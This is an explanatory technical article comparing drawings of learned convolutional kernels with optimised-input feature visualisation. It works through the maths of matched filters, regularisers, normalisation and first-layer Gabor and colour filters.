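# Looking at learned convolutional kernels alongside optimised-input feature visualisation

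## What is a convolutional kernel, and what are the two ways of picturing what it has learned?

A convolutional neural network is a program, most often used on images, that passes its input through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Most of these layers slide small grids of numbers over their input and record the response at each position. Each grid is called a *kernel*, and its numbers are called *weights*. The weights start at arbitrary values, and training gradually adjusts them, over many labelled images, to reduce the network's errors.

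There are two ways to picture what a kernel has learned. One is to draw its grid of weights as an image. The other, *feature visualisation*, keeps the weights fixed and searches for an input image that makes a chosen part of the network respond strongly. Both methods can produce similar pictures, such as striped patches or coloured blobs, but they go wrong in different ways.

### One kernel, worked by hand

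Take this 3×3 kernel, which image-processing textbooks call a Sobel kernel:

```
-1   0   1
-2   0   2
-1   0   1
```

Applying the kernel means laying it over a 3×3 patch of a grey image, multiplying each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adding up the nine products. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech describe this as "elementwise multiplication and sum". Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 10 (white). On a flat patch where every pixel is 5, the left column contributes −20, the right column +20 and the middle column nothing, so the response is 0. Any flat patch gives 0, however bright, because the weights sum to zero.

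If a patch has a white right column and is black everywhere else, only the right-hand products are nonzero, and the response is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. With the white column on the left instead, the response is −40. A horizontal edge (two black rows above a white one) gives −10 + 10 = 0. So this kernel detects vertical edges, and the sign of the response shows which side is brighter.

Convolution repeats that sum at every position. If every row of an image reads 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, the kernel fits in three places across, and each row of the output reads 0, 40, 40. (Strictly, mathematicians flip the kernel before they slide it. Neural-network libraries skip the flip and keep the name.)

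The *stride* is the number of pixels the kernel moves between one sum and the next. *Padding* is a border, usually of zeros, around the input, and it keeps the output from shrinking. The output width is

$$\frac{\text{input width} + 2 \times \text{padding} - \text{kernel width}}{\text{stride}} + 1.$$

In an example from Hacettepe University, a 5×5 kernel with stride 1 and padding 2 turns an input 32 pixels wide into an output of the same width. Without padding, the output would be 28 wide. But padding can also make a kernel respond to an edge that isn't in the image. Halfway down the left border of a uniformly white image, the edge kernel covers one column of padding zeros and two columns of tens, so it outputs 40.

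After the sum, the network adds a constant called the bias and usually applies a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which is the function max(0, x). It leaves 40 as 40 and turns −40 into 0. A bright-to-dark edge and a blank wall then give the same output, so detecting both kinds of edge requires a second kernel with the signs reversed. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical layer as convolution and ReLU, optionally followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and by a step that evens out the responses across the layer.

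### From kernels to filters

A colour image consists of three maps of values, called *channels*, one each for red, green and blue. A layer that takes three channels as input needs three kernels for each output map, one per channel, and adds their responses together. The stack of kernels that produces one output map is called a *filter*, and the map itself is an output channel, which the next layer takes as input.

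The stack can detect things that no single kernel in it detects. For example, two brightness-edge kernels form a colour-edge filter when the stack has the edge kernel in the red channel, its negative in the green channel and an all-zero kernel in the blue. A black-to-white edge then gives 40 − 40 = 0, while an edge from pure green on the left to pure red on the right gives 40 + 40 = 80.

A *unit* is one output channel, or that channel at one position, treated as a detector. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) point out in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* that all positions in a channel share the same filter, so they favour the same kind of pattern.

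The weights of a whole layer therefore form an array with four dimensions: height, width, input channels, output channels. Fix the last two and what remains is a single kernel. For real sizes, the usual reference is AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe in a reprint of their 2012 paper. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11×11×3, an array of 11×11×3×96, or 34,848 weights. Its third layer has 384 filters of 3×3×256, which makes 98,304 separate 3×3 kernels. (The paper uses "kernel" for the whole stack. Usage in the field is loose, and it pays to check which is meant.)

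A unit's *receptive field* is the region of the original image that can affect it. In a first layer of 3×3 kernels, the field is 3 pixels across. A unit in a second such layer reads a 3×3 block of first-layer positions, whose fields overlap, so its own field is 5 pixels across. Pooling makes the field grow faster. Yu and colleagues report that in VGG, a deeper network in which every kernel is 3×3, the field reaches 40 pixels at the seventh convolutional layer and 196 at the thirteenth.

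### Drawing the weights

A first-layer filter is easy to draw because its input channels are colours. At each position it has three weights, for red, green and blue, just as a pixel has three colour values. An 11×11×3 filter therefore has the same shape as an 11×11 colour image.

A filter with 256 input channels can't be drawn as a single colour image, because a screen has only three primary colours. One could print 256 separate grey grids, but the bigger problem is that the channels no longer stand for anything visible. A weight of 0.3 on channel 137 means "a bit more of whatever channel 137 detects", and the grid doesn't show what that is. This is why people mostly drew only first-layer filters, as Zeiler and Fergus observed in 2013. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues still found it rare for anyone to look at weights in deeper layers when they wrote *Visualizing Weights* (2021).

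Pictures of first-layer kernels were already common by 2009, but the AlexNet version is the one most people have seen. The network cut the error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest to 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and the image of its 96 filters spread along with that result. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, still reproduces the filters, which show oriented edge and frequency detectors beside blobs of opposed colours.

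Drawing a kernel as an image requires choosing a brightness for zero, because weights can be negative and brightness cannot. The sensible convention is to make zero mid-grey, with negative weights darker and positive ones lighter. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and *m* is the largest absolute weight the scale has to cover, a weight *w* gets brightness ½ + *w*/(2*m*). For the edge kernel *m* is 2, so its weights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

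By default, many plotting tools instead map the smallest value to black and the largest to white. This makes no difference for the edge kernel, but it is misleading for a blurring kernel with rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2), (1, 2, 1). The corners appear black, as if they suppressed the response, even though every weight is positive. On the zero-centred scale, the corners have a value of 0.625 and correctly appear a little lighter than grey.

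The choice of *m* matters more. Scaling per filter gives each filter its own *m*; scaling per layer uses one *m* for all of them. Suppose that a layer contains the edge kernel and also this one:

```
 0.002  -0.001   0.000
-0.002   0.001   0.002
 0.001  -0.002  -0.001
```

| | Edge kernel | Near-zero kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute weight | 2 | 0.002 |
| Brightness range, scaled per filter | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
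| Brightness range, scaled per layer | 0 to 1 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 |
| Largest response to pixels from 0 to 10 | 40 | 0.06 |

Scaling each filter separately gives the two kernels equal contrast, and one seems full of bold, scrambled structure. When the whole layer shares one scale, that kernel becomes a plain grey square beside an edge detector. The shared scale is much more accurate, because the grey kernel's strongest possible response is several hundred times weaker than the edge detector's.

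Per-layer scaling fails in the opposite case, when one filter has much larger weights than the others. Zeiler and Fergus saw a few first-layer filters come to dominate during training, and when they displayed the layer without limiting filter size, one filter made the rest hard to see. If a single filter had weights up to 40, the edge kernel beside it would shrink to a range of 0.475 to 0.525 and be almost invisible. They fixed this in the network itself by scaling any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1 back to that value. For anyone who only wants to look at the filters, it is safer to draw the layer both ways or print each filter's largest weight beside it. A low-contrast filter may still be useful, because a later normalising step can amplify a weak response.

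### Optimising an input

Feature visualisation goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who wanted pictures of units beyond the first layer, where drawing the weights does not help. They asked which input, among all inputs of a fixed overall size ρ, makes the unit respond most:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x)$$

Here *x* is the image and *a*(*x*) is the unit's response, which they measured before the non-linear step. This matters with a ReLU, because its gradient is zero when the unit is switched off, so the search would have no direction to move in. The search is gradient ascent. It starts from random pixels, computes how much the response would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the response, and repeats until the response stops growing.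 Training also uses gradients, but to change the weights. Here, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) stress in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, the weights are frozen and the image changes.

One step on the edge kernel shows the mechanics. The response is a weighted sum, so brightening a pixel by one changes it by exactly that pixel's weight. Starting from a flat patch of fives, a step of size 1 gives

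```
4   5   6
3   5   7
4   5   6
```

and the response rises from 0 to 12. The next step takes it to 24, and nothing ever stops it. That is why Erhan and colleagues fixed the size of the input, rescaling the image after every step to the average size of the training examples. They also noted that for a first-layer unit the result is proportional to the filter itself.

Their networks were small and not convolutional, trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of natural images. Simonyan and colleagues (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the class outputs of a larger, convolutional classifier. One can also optimise the input for a unit at a single position, which yields one patch the size of its receptive field, or for a whole channel, which tends to fill the image with repeats of the pattern. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*,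 mostly used whole channels.

On deep networks, maximising *a*(*x*) alone produces images that look meaningless to people. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a version of AlexNet classifies as a bell pepper but that looks to a person like coloured static. Olah and colleagues trace part of the problem to strides and pooling, which imprint checkerboard patterns on the gradient, but they say they do not fully understand it. In practice, researchers subtract a penalty *R*(*x*), called a *regulariser*, and maximise *a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*) instead.

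A norm penalty grows with the overall size of the pixel values, so it discourages extreme values. It serves the same purpose as fixing that overall size in the 2009 version.

A smoothness penalty, commonly *total variation*, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A flat 3×3 patch scores 0, the black-and-white edge patch from earlier scores 30, and a checkerboard of zeros and tens scores 120. The checkerboard should score highest, but the penalty also discourages the edge, which is the pattern the edge kernel responds to. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties suppress real fine detail along with the noise. Blurring the image slightly at each step has much the same effect.

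Small random shifts suppress fine checkerboard patterns without an explicit penalty. Before each step, the software moves the image by a few pixels, and often rotates or rescales it slightly. A one-pixel checkerboard shifted by one pixel becomes its own negative, so the next step tends to undo any gain from the previous one. An edge moved by one pixel can still score 40, as the sliding example showed.

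*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) combined several regularisers because earlier images had been hard to recognise, and combining them has been normal practice since. A learned prior is an even stronger regulariser. It uses a second network, trained to generate realistic images, and limits the search to images that network can produce.

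### What each picture depends on

The kernel picture depends only on the weights and the display scale, so anyone using the same weights and scale gets the same image. But it covers only one layer. A kernel in VGG's thirteenth convolutional layer is a grid of 3×3 weights, and the grid doesn't show what the twelve convolutional layers below it do to the 196×196-pixel square that can affect the unit.

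The optimised input does reflect those layers, since the gradient runs through all of them. But it also depends on the starting point and the regulariser, as well as the weights. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern, though this agreement broke down on patches of 20×20 pixels. Nguyen and colleagues report that in later networks, different random starts still often produce similar images, but starting from averages of different groups of training images can reveal different things that the same unit responds to. Agreement between random starts is therefore weak evidence that an image shows everything a unit responds to.

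The regulariser probably matters more. A weak one may produce static, while a learned prior may produce something like a photograph. Olah and colleagues warn that it is then unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. In their article, adding a term to the objective also changed the interpretation of one unit. The ordinary optimised input showed a pair of eyes under downward curves, apparently the top of a dog's head. When they optimised several images together, with a term that favoured differences between them, some images showed fur without eyes. Photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat, supported the interpretation that the unit responds to fur.

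## When must the picture of a filter and the optimised input agree?

The picture of a filter and the optimised input must agree for a unit in the first layer, provided the search limits only the input's overall size. This is because, as Erhan and colleagues noted, such a unit's response is a linear function of its input. The algebra that proves this also gives the exact difference between the two pictures when the search uses some other limit, such as a range of allowed pixel values or a penalty on roughness.

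### The first-layer result

Let *w* be the list of a filter's weights, and *x* the list of pixel values beneath it, in the same order. For a colour filter, both lists cover all three channels. We measure pixel values from mid-grey, so 0 is grey, positive values are lighter and negative values are darker. Before the ReLU, the unit's response is *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w*·*x* is the sum of the products of matching entries and *b* is the bias. The overall size, or norm, of *x*, written ‖*x*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

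Suppose *x* must have norm 1, and let *u* = *w*/‖*w*‖ be the filter rescaled to norm 1. A squared distance cannot be negative, so

$$0 \le \lVert x-u\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,u\cdot x + \lVert u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot x.$$

Let *w* be the filter's weights, not all zero, let *u* = *w*/‖*w*‖, and let *x* be any input of length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, *u*·*x* is at most 1, so *w*·*x* is at most ‖*w*‖, with equality only when *x* = *u*. The input that produces the largest response is therefore the filter itself, up to contrast. Engineers call a detector whose weights copy its target pattern a matched filter.

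The squared weights of the edge kernel from the worked example sum to 12, so its norm is 3.46. When the kernel is rescaled to norm 1 and used as the input, it scores 3.46. A uniform edge, with −1 down the left column and +1 down the right, scores only 3.27 at the same norm. The optimal input has the same heavier middle row as the kernel.

The search also cannot get stuck at a local optimum, because a weighted sum on a sphere has only one peak. Deep in a network, it can get stuck. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) used the norm-1 constraint when optimising an input for a unit that responds to faces, and warned that the numerical search is prone to local optima.

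Replacing the fixed norm with a penalty gives the same picture. The search then maximises *w*·*x* − (λ/2)‖*x*‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is *w* − λ*x*, which is zero only at

$$x^* = \frac{w}{\lambda}.$$

Each gradient step of size ε multiplies the remaining distance to *w*/λ by 1 − ελ. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, about half a per cent of the starting noise remains after fifty steps, so the random start has little effect on the final image.

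A ReLU passes positive values through unchanged, so it doesn't affect the result once the unit is active, but it can stop the search from reaching that result. If the edge kernel has a bias of −7 and λ = 1, the input *x* = *w* produces a response of 12 − 7 = 5 but incurs a penalty of 6, for a total of −1. A plain grey image scores 0, so it is the optimum. With λ = 0.5 the optimum moves to 2*w*, which scores 17 − 12 = 5 and shows the kernel's pattern again. If the bias is so negative that no allowed input can activate the unit, every input ties at zero and there is no optimised input, although the kernel can still be drawn.

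All of this concerns a unit at one position, and optimising a whole channel is different even in the first layer. If the objective is the sum of the pre-ReLU responses at all positions, each pixel away from the border is multiplied by every weight of the kernel exactly once, so its gradient is the sum of the weights. For the edge kernel that sum is zero, and the search changes only the borders of the image. If the ReLU is included, positions where it outputs zero drop out of the sum and the gradient no longer cancels. For a fixed norm, and ignoring borders, the best image for the edge kernel then consists of vertical stripes two pixels wide. The stripes have the right orientation, but a reader could not recover the weights (1, 2, 1) from them.

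### Limits on pixel values

Screens and image files allow only a limited range of brightness, so many searches restrict each pixel instead of the overall norm. Let every pixel lie between −1 and 1. Each term *wᵢxᵢ* is then largest when the pixel goes all the way to the end of the range that matches the sign of its weight:

$$x_i^* = \operatorname{sign}(w_i).$$

For the edge kernel the two candidates are the kernel divided by 2, so that it fits the range, and the optimum:

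```
kernel / 2             optimum
-0.5   0   0.5         -1   0   1
-1     0   1           -1   0   1
-0.5   0   0.5         -1   0   1
```

The first scores 6 and the second 8. The optimum no longer shows the difference between weights of 1 and 2. The zeros in its middle column are also a convention, because a pixel with zero weight has no gradient and would keep its random starting value in a real search.

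The loss of magnitudes matters most for weak kernels. The near-zero kernel from the discussion of display scales has weights no larger than 0.002, yet eight of the nine pixels in its optimised input are fully black or fully white. This input looks as bold as the edge detector's, but it produces a response of only 0.012.

Some penalties lie between the two cases. Nguyen and colleagues list several methods that penalise extreme pixels through a norm with an adjustable power α. If the penalty is (λ/α) times the sum of |*xᵢ*|^α, the optimum has

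$$|x_i^*| = \left(\frac{|w_i|}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

At α = 2 this is the matched filter, and a weight of 2 gives a pixel twice as strong as a weight of 1 does. At α = 6 the ratio falls to 1.15. As α grows, the formula approaches the sign rule.

How much can one recover from a picture made under pixel limits? *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) treats this as a formal problem. The user receives a unit's best input, its worst input and the responses to both, and has to predict the response to any other input. Pixels run from 0 to 1. For a weighted sum plus a constant, the best and worst inputs sit at corners of the allowed range, and a corner contains very little information. A variant of the paper's construction needs only two pixels:

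$$f = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1, \qquad g = 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9.$$

Both functions are lowest at (0, 1), where they equal 0, and highest at (1, 0), where they equal 1, so the user gets the same pictures and scores for both. But an all-white patch gives 0.9 under *f* and 0.1 under *g*, because *f* depends mostly on the left pixel and *g* mostly on the right.

The paper adds that the problem is specific to bounded inputs and that regularisation could fix it. One can check this for a first-layer unit with pixels between −1 and 1 and a norm penalty. The optimum is *w*/λ, with values outside the range clipped to the nearest limit. If λ is at least as large as the largest absolute weight, nothing is clipped and the picture is the kernel again. For the edge kernel, λ = 2 gives the exact kernel, λ = 1.5 gives pixels of 0.67 and 1, and λ = 1 gives the sign pattern. The choice of λ therefore determines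 whether the picture contains the weights or only their signs. Erhan and colleagues tried restricting pixels to between 0 and 1 on handwritten digits, got worse results, and saw no need for a filter-like picture to stay within the range of real images.

### Smoothness penalties

The penalties that make optimised inputs look natural also change first-layer pictures, and here the effect is easy to underestimate. Take the norm penalty with λ = 1 and add (μ/2)‖*Dx*‖², where *D* computes the differences between neighbouring pixels and μ sets how strongly the search dislikes them. Setting the gradient *w* − *x* − μ*D*ᵀ*Dx* to zero gives

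$$x^* = (I + \mu D^{\mathsf T}D)^{-1} w,$$

where *I* leaves a list unchanged. The inverse matrix is a blur, so the optimised input is a blurred kernel.

In one dimension, with the last pixel next to the first, *D*ᵀ*D* replaces each pixel by twice its value minus its two neighbours. On a constant pattern that gives zero, so the constant pattern survives intact. On an alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) it gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 times the original, so the pattern shrinks by a factor of 1 + 4μ. Other regular patterns fall between the two:

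| Pattern in the kernel | Fraction left, μ = 1 | Fraction left, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth wave, 8 pixels long | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Stripes two pixels wide | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Alternating pixels | 0.20 | 0.02 |

In two dimensions, with the penalty running in both directions, a checkerboard at μ = 1 shrinks to one ninth.

The row of weights (2, 0, 2, 0) is a constant 1 plus alternating noise of the same strength. Drawn directly, it appears as high-contrast stripes. The optimised input at μ = 1 is (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8), a bright patch with a faint ripple. Someone who saw only the optimised input would probably call the filter a clean brightness detector.

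Total variation, in its usual form, adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, and it can remove the ripple completely. Maximising *w*·*x* − ½‖*x*‖² minus a total-variation penalty has the same solution as minimising ½‖*x* − *w*‖² plus that penalty. The second problem is a standard way to remove noise from a photograph, applied here to the kernel. With weight 1 on the penalty, (2, 0, 2, 0) becomes exactly (1, 1, 1, 1). The penalty is still in use; *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) minimises total variation at every update of its search.

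*Feature Visualization* describes blurring the image at each step as a norm penalty that grows with spatial frequency, which matches the behaviour in the table. Random shifts also have a blurring effect. If the image moves one pixel left, stays still or moves one pixel right with equal chance, the search on average maximises the response of the mean of three shifted kernels. The middle row of the edge kernel, (−2, 0, 2), becomes (−0.67, −0.67, 0, 0.67, 0.67). This averaging makes the edge wider and weaker, and reduces alternating noise to a third of its strength.

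When an input is optimised for a first-layer filter at a single position with only a norm penalty, any fine static in the result comes from the filter's weights. Adding a smoothness penalty hides that static.

### Averaging random inputs

A third method produces a picture of a unit without using its weights or a gradient. The experimenter shows the unit many random images, multiplies each image by the response it produced, and averages the results. Neuroscientists call this spike-triggered averaging and use it to map what cells in the retina and visual cortex respond to.

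Suppose the pixels are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², which is what "white noise" means. For a linear unit without a bias, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[(w\cdot x)\,x] = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\mathsf T}]\,w = \sigma^2 w.$$

So the average is a multiple of the filter *w*. If the noise is also Gaussian, this remains true after a ReLU. Each noise image is the sum of a part along *w* and a remainder. The response depends only on the part along *w*, and the remainder is independent of that part and averages to zero, so only a multiple of *w* is left. For a ReLU with no bias, the multiple is σ²/2.

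If neighbouring pixels are correlated, the input covariance *C* = E[*xx*ᵀ] is no longer a multiple of *I*, and the average is *Cw*. With two pixels of variance 1 and correlation 0.9, a unit with weights (1, 0) produces the average (1, 0.9), so both pixels appear to matter even though the unit ignores the second. Weights of (1, −1) shrink to (0.1, −0.1), while (1, 1) grows to (1.9, 1.9). Neighbouring pixels in photographs correlate strongly, so averaging photographs instead of noise blurs the kernel. Multiplying the average by the inverse of *C* corrects this, which amounts to fitting the responses by least-squares regression.

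*Cw* also appears in feature visualisation. *Feature Visualization* recommends taking gradient steps in coordinates that remove the correlations between pixels, because this makes the search easier. For a linear unit, each such step moves the pixels in the direction *Cw* instead of *w*. As the article notes, changing coordinates doesn't move the optimum. But a linear unit with no penalty has no optimum, so the coordinates determine which picture emerges.

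Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, tested the averaging method on two trained networks. The first, a small network for the handwritten digits of MNIST, had 5×5 kernels in its first layer. The second, for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, had 3×3 kernels throughout. They fed each network a million random patterns, recorded the responses of single units at several depths, and compared the resulting averages with the trained weights. They describe the averages and weights as "exactly the same" for both datasets.

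The printed comparison covers only first-layer weights and was made by eye, without a similarity score. "Exactly" can only mean up to a scale factor and sampling error, but a million patterns is plenty for kernels this small. For the edge kernel, measured before the ReLU with noise of variance 1, the typical error would be about 0.004 on weights of 1 and 2. The algebra requires a match in the first layer, so the result is better read as a check on the procedure than as a discovery about these networks.

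Some filters in the CIFAR-10 network were dead when it used ReLUs, so Borji and Lin replaced the ReLUs in its convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function that never goes completely flat. A dead filter multiplies every noise image by zero, which leaves nothing to average, but its kernel can still be inspected.

They also averaged the noise images that a classifier assigned to each class, and these averages matched the weights much less closely. Their test case was logistic regression on MNIST, which computes one weighted sum per digit and picks the largest. When used as templates for recognising test digits, the model's actual weights were right 83.8% of the time and the noise averages 47.6%. Some of the gap is expected, because a noise image is assigned to class 3 only if the sum for 3 is larger than the other nine. The average for class 3 is therefore a mixture of differences between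 its weights and those of the other digits. Recovering one clean filter requires the response of a single unit rather than a comparison between several.

### Normalisation

For most networks, the software first subtracts a mean from each colour channel of the image and divides the result by a standard deviation *s*. A weight *w* on that channel therefore acts as *w*/*s* on the raw pixels, and the optimised input depends on whether the search measures the image's size before or after this step.

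Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 on red and 1 on blue, with *s* = 0.2 for red and 0.25 for blue. Drawing the filter directly shows the two colours at equal strength. If a search limits the norm of the raw image, red comes out stronger, in the ratio 5 to 4. If it instead limits the norm of the normalised image, and the result is converted back to raw pixels for display, blue is stronger by the same ratio. This distortion is mild, but it is worse when the preprocessing also removes correlations between pixels, because the raw-pixel filter then differs from the drawn kernel in shape as well as colour. Erhan and colleagues used natural-image patches that had been preprocessed this way.

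Batch normalisation acts on the other side of the filter. It rescales each unit's response using the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of that response over training data, then applies two learned numbers, γ and β:

$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x - m}{s} + \beta.$$

After training, *m* and *s* stay fixed, so this is still a weighted sum, with effective weights γ*w*/*s*. If γ is positive, the optimised input is proportional to the kernel as before. If γ is negative, the optimised input is the kernel's negative, so a filter drawn as dark-to-light responds best to light-to-dark. Multiplying each kernel by its γ/*s* before drawing corrects the sign.

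Normalisation also sets the standard deviation of the response over the training data to |γ|, however large or small the kernel's weights are (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The near-zero kernel and the edge kernel can therefore have outputs of similar strength. When kernels are drawn on a per-layer scale, a grey square is good evidence of a weak filter only if no normalisation follows, or if the drawing includes the normalisation.

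The software must also use the fixed values of *m* and *s* during the search. If it recomputes them from the image being optimised, the average of a whole channel before the ReLU always equals β, so there is nothing to maximise.

### Why the equality stops at the second layer

A second-layer unit adds up first-layer responses after the ReLU has acted on them. Let the first-layer filters be *w*ₖ with biases *b*ₖ, and let *v*ₖ be the second-layer weights, with *k* running over all the channels and positions the unit reads. Leaving out the unit's own bias,

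$$a(x) = \sum_k v_k \max(0,\; w_k\cdot x + b_k), \qquad \nabla a(x) = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} v_k w_k.$$

The gradient ∇*a* is a mixture of first-layer filters that depends on which of them the current image switches on. This unit therefore has different weights for each pattern of active filters, whereas a first-layer unit has the same weights for every image.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) notes that ReLU networks with convolutional layers are *piecewise affine*, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions and the network computes a weighted sum plus a constant within each. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) uses this fact to calculate how likely each weighted sum is to apply when the inputs are random. The matched-filter argument still holds within one region, but the input it gives may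 lie outside that region, where a different sum applies.

The methods can give different results when a second-layer unit combines two opposite edge detectors. Suppose the first-layer filters are *w* and −*w*, and the unit adds their rectified outputs with weights *v*ₖ = 1 and no biases. Its response is |*w*·*x*|, so it detects an edge whichever side is brighter. The optimised input is *w* or −*w*, depending on the random start. Averaging white-noise images weighted by the unit's response gives a blank image, because each image and its negative produce the same response and cancel. Adding the first-layer filters in proportion to *v*ₖ also gives a blank image.

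In a sense the first-layer result still holds for the second layer, with the first-layer responses as the input. If the search could choose those responses freely, at a fixed norm, the best choice would be proportional to *v*, with its negative entries set to zero because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Here both edge detectors would be on equally strongly, but no image can do that, since an image that switches one on switches the other off. The second-layer kernel accurately shows the responses that would excite the unit most, but there may be no image that produces them.

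How much the two pictures differ in practice depends on the network. Erhan and colleagues used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU. The gradient then weights each first-layer filter by *v*ₖ times the local slope of the curve, and if no first-layer unit is near the flat ends, it points in roughly the same direction as the simple weighted sum of filters. They compared that sum, built from 100 first-layer filters per unit, with optimised inputs for second-layer units of a network trained on handwritten digits. The two shared some features, but the weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of what the optimised inputs showed, and the optimised inputs were sharper. They judged this by eye and regretted having no objective measure.

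Averages also become less informative with depth. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) averaged the images that most strongly activated units in ResNet34, a 34-layer image classifier. At higher layers, the averages showed only simple trends, while optimised inputs showed detail.

The detail in an optimised input doesn't have the kind of guarantee that a first-layer picture has. *Don't trust your eyes* proves that for piecewise affine functions with bounded inputs, knowing the best and worst inputs and their scores cannot guarantee better predictions than always guessing halfway between the two scores. This is a worst-case theorem that uses functions chosen to make the user's predictions fail, and the paper leaves open how often training produces such functions.

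## What do first-layer filters look like after training, and what do the differences between them show?

A drawing of a first-layer filter also shows the pattern that excites its unit most, so a reader can survey a whole first layer at a glance. In networks trained on photographs, the same few patterns keep turning up. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, report that the first convolutional layer of every vision model they examined consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. (InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Its own first-layer filters are messier versions of the same types.)

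A *Gabor filter* is a wave that fades out away from its centre. If *x* runs to the right from the centre and *y* runs downwards, its weights are

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right),$$

where *x*′ = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ and *y*′ = −*x* sin θ + *y* cos θ. Each parameter changes one visible property:

- λ is the wavelength, the distance in pixels from one light stripe to the next.
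- θ turns the whole pattern.
- ψ, the phase, slides the stripes while the fade stays put. A phase of 0 puts a light stripe in the centre, −90° puts a dark-to-light edge there, and adding 180° swaps light and dark.
- σ sets how quickly the pattern fades, so σ/λ determines how many stripes are visible.
- γ stretches the patch along its stripes if it is below 1 and shortens it if it is above 1.

The edge kernel from the earlier examples is a Gabor filter with θ = 0, ψ = −90°, λ = 4, γ = 1 and σ = 0.85. The wave is −1, 0, 1 across the three columns, and the fade multiplies the pixels beside the centre by ½ and the corners by ¼. The right-hand column becomes ¼, ½, ¼, which is the kernel's (1, 2, 1) divided by 4.

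Learned Gabor filters are mostly grey, with similar weights in red, green and blue. Colour filters usually vary more slowly across the patch. A colour blob has positive weights for one colour and negative weights for its opposite, with little change from pixel to pixel. For example, a blob with weights of 1 on blue and −½ on both red and green outputs 0 for any shade of grey and responds to blue. A colour-opponent edge has one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, like the red and green filter built by hand earlier.

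### Kernel size

AlexNet's first-layer kernels are 11×11, those of InceptionV1 and the ResNet family are 7×7, and VGG's are 3×3. The shortest wavelength a pixel grid can represent is 2 pixels, so an 11×11 kernel can fit a full cycle of any wavelength from 2 to 11 pixels, a 7×7 kernel from 2 to 7, and a 3×3 kernel only from 2 to 3.

This is why AlexNet's filters are the ones that look like textbook Gabor patches, with several stripes and a visible fade, though they cover some middle frequencies thinly. A 3×3 kernel has room for little more than a light side and a dark side, a spot, or a flat colour, so a plain-looking 3×3 first layer is not evidence of poor training. A network with 3×3 kernels can still detect longer waves by combining several layers. Three such layers cover a 7×7 region, but because there are ReLUs between them, no single plot of the weights shows what they detect together.

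Vision transformers also have a layer of this kind. It cuts an image into square patches, often 16×16 pixels, and computes several hundred weighted sums of each patch's pixels. This is a convolution whose stride equals its kernel width, and the weights in each sum form a 16×16×3 filter that can be drawn. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", the 2020 paper that introduced the vision transformer, shows the leading *principal components* of these filters instead of the filters themselves. The components are patterns at right angles to one another, chosen so that mixtures of the first few reproduce the filters as closely as possible. They look like smooth waves and colour patterns.

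These principal components may not match any individual filter. Let *V* be the vertical-edge kernel and *H* the same kernel turned to detect horizontal edges, and suppose a layer contains 2*V* + *H*, 2*V* − *H* and the negatives of both. Every filter in the layer detects a tilted edge, but the principal components are *V* and *H*. Clean waves among the components therefore show which patterns the filters are mixtures of, but not whether any unit detects one of those waves by itself.

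### Similarity and opposite pairs

The usual way to compare two filters is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

It is 1 for filters that differ only in contrast, 0 for filters at right angles, and −1 for a filter and its negative. The vertical and horizontal edge kernels score 0, because their four nonzero products are 1, −1, −1 and 1. A diagonal version,

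```
 0   1   2
-1   0   1
-2  -1   0
```

scores 8/12 = 0.67 against the vertical kernel.

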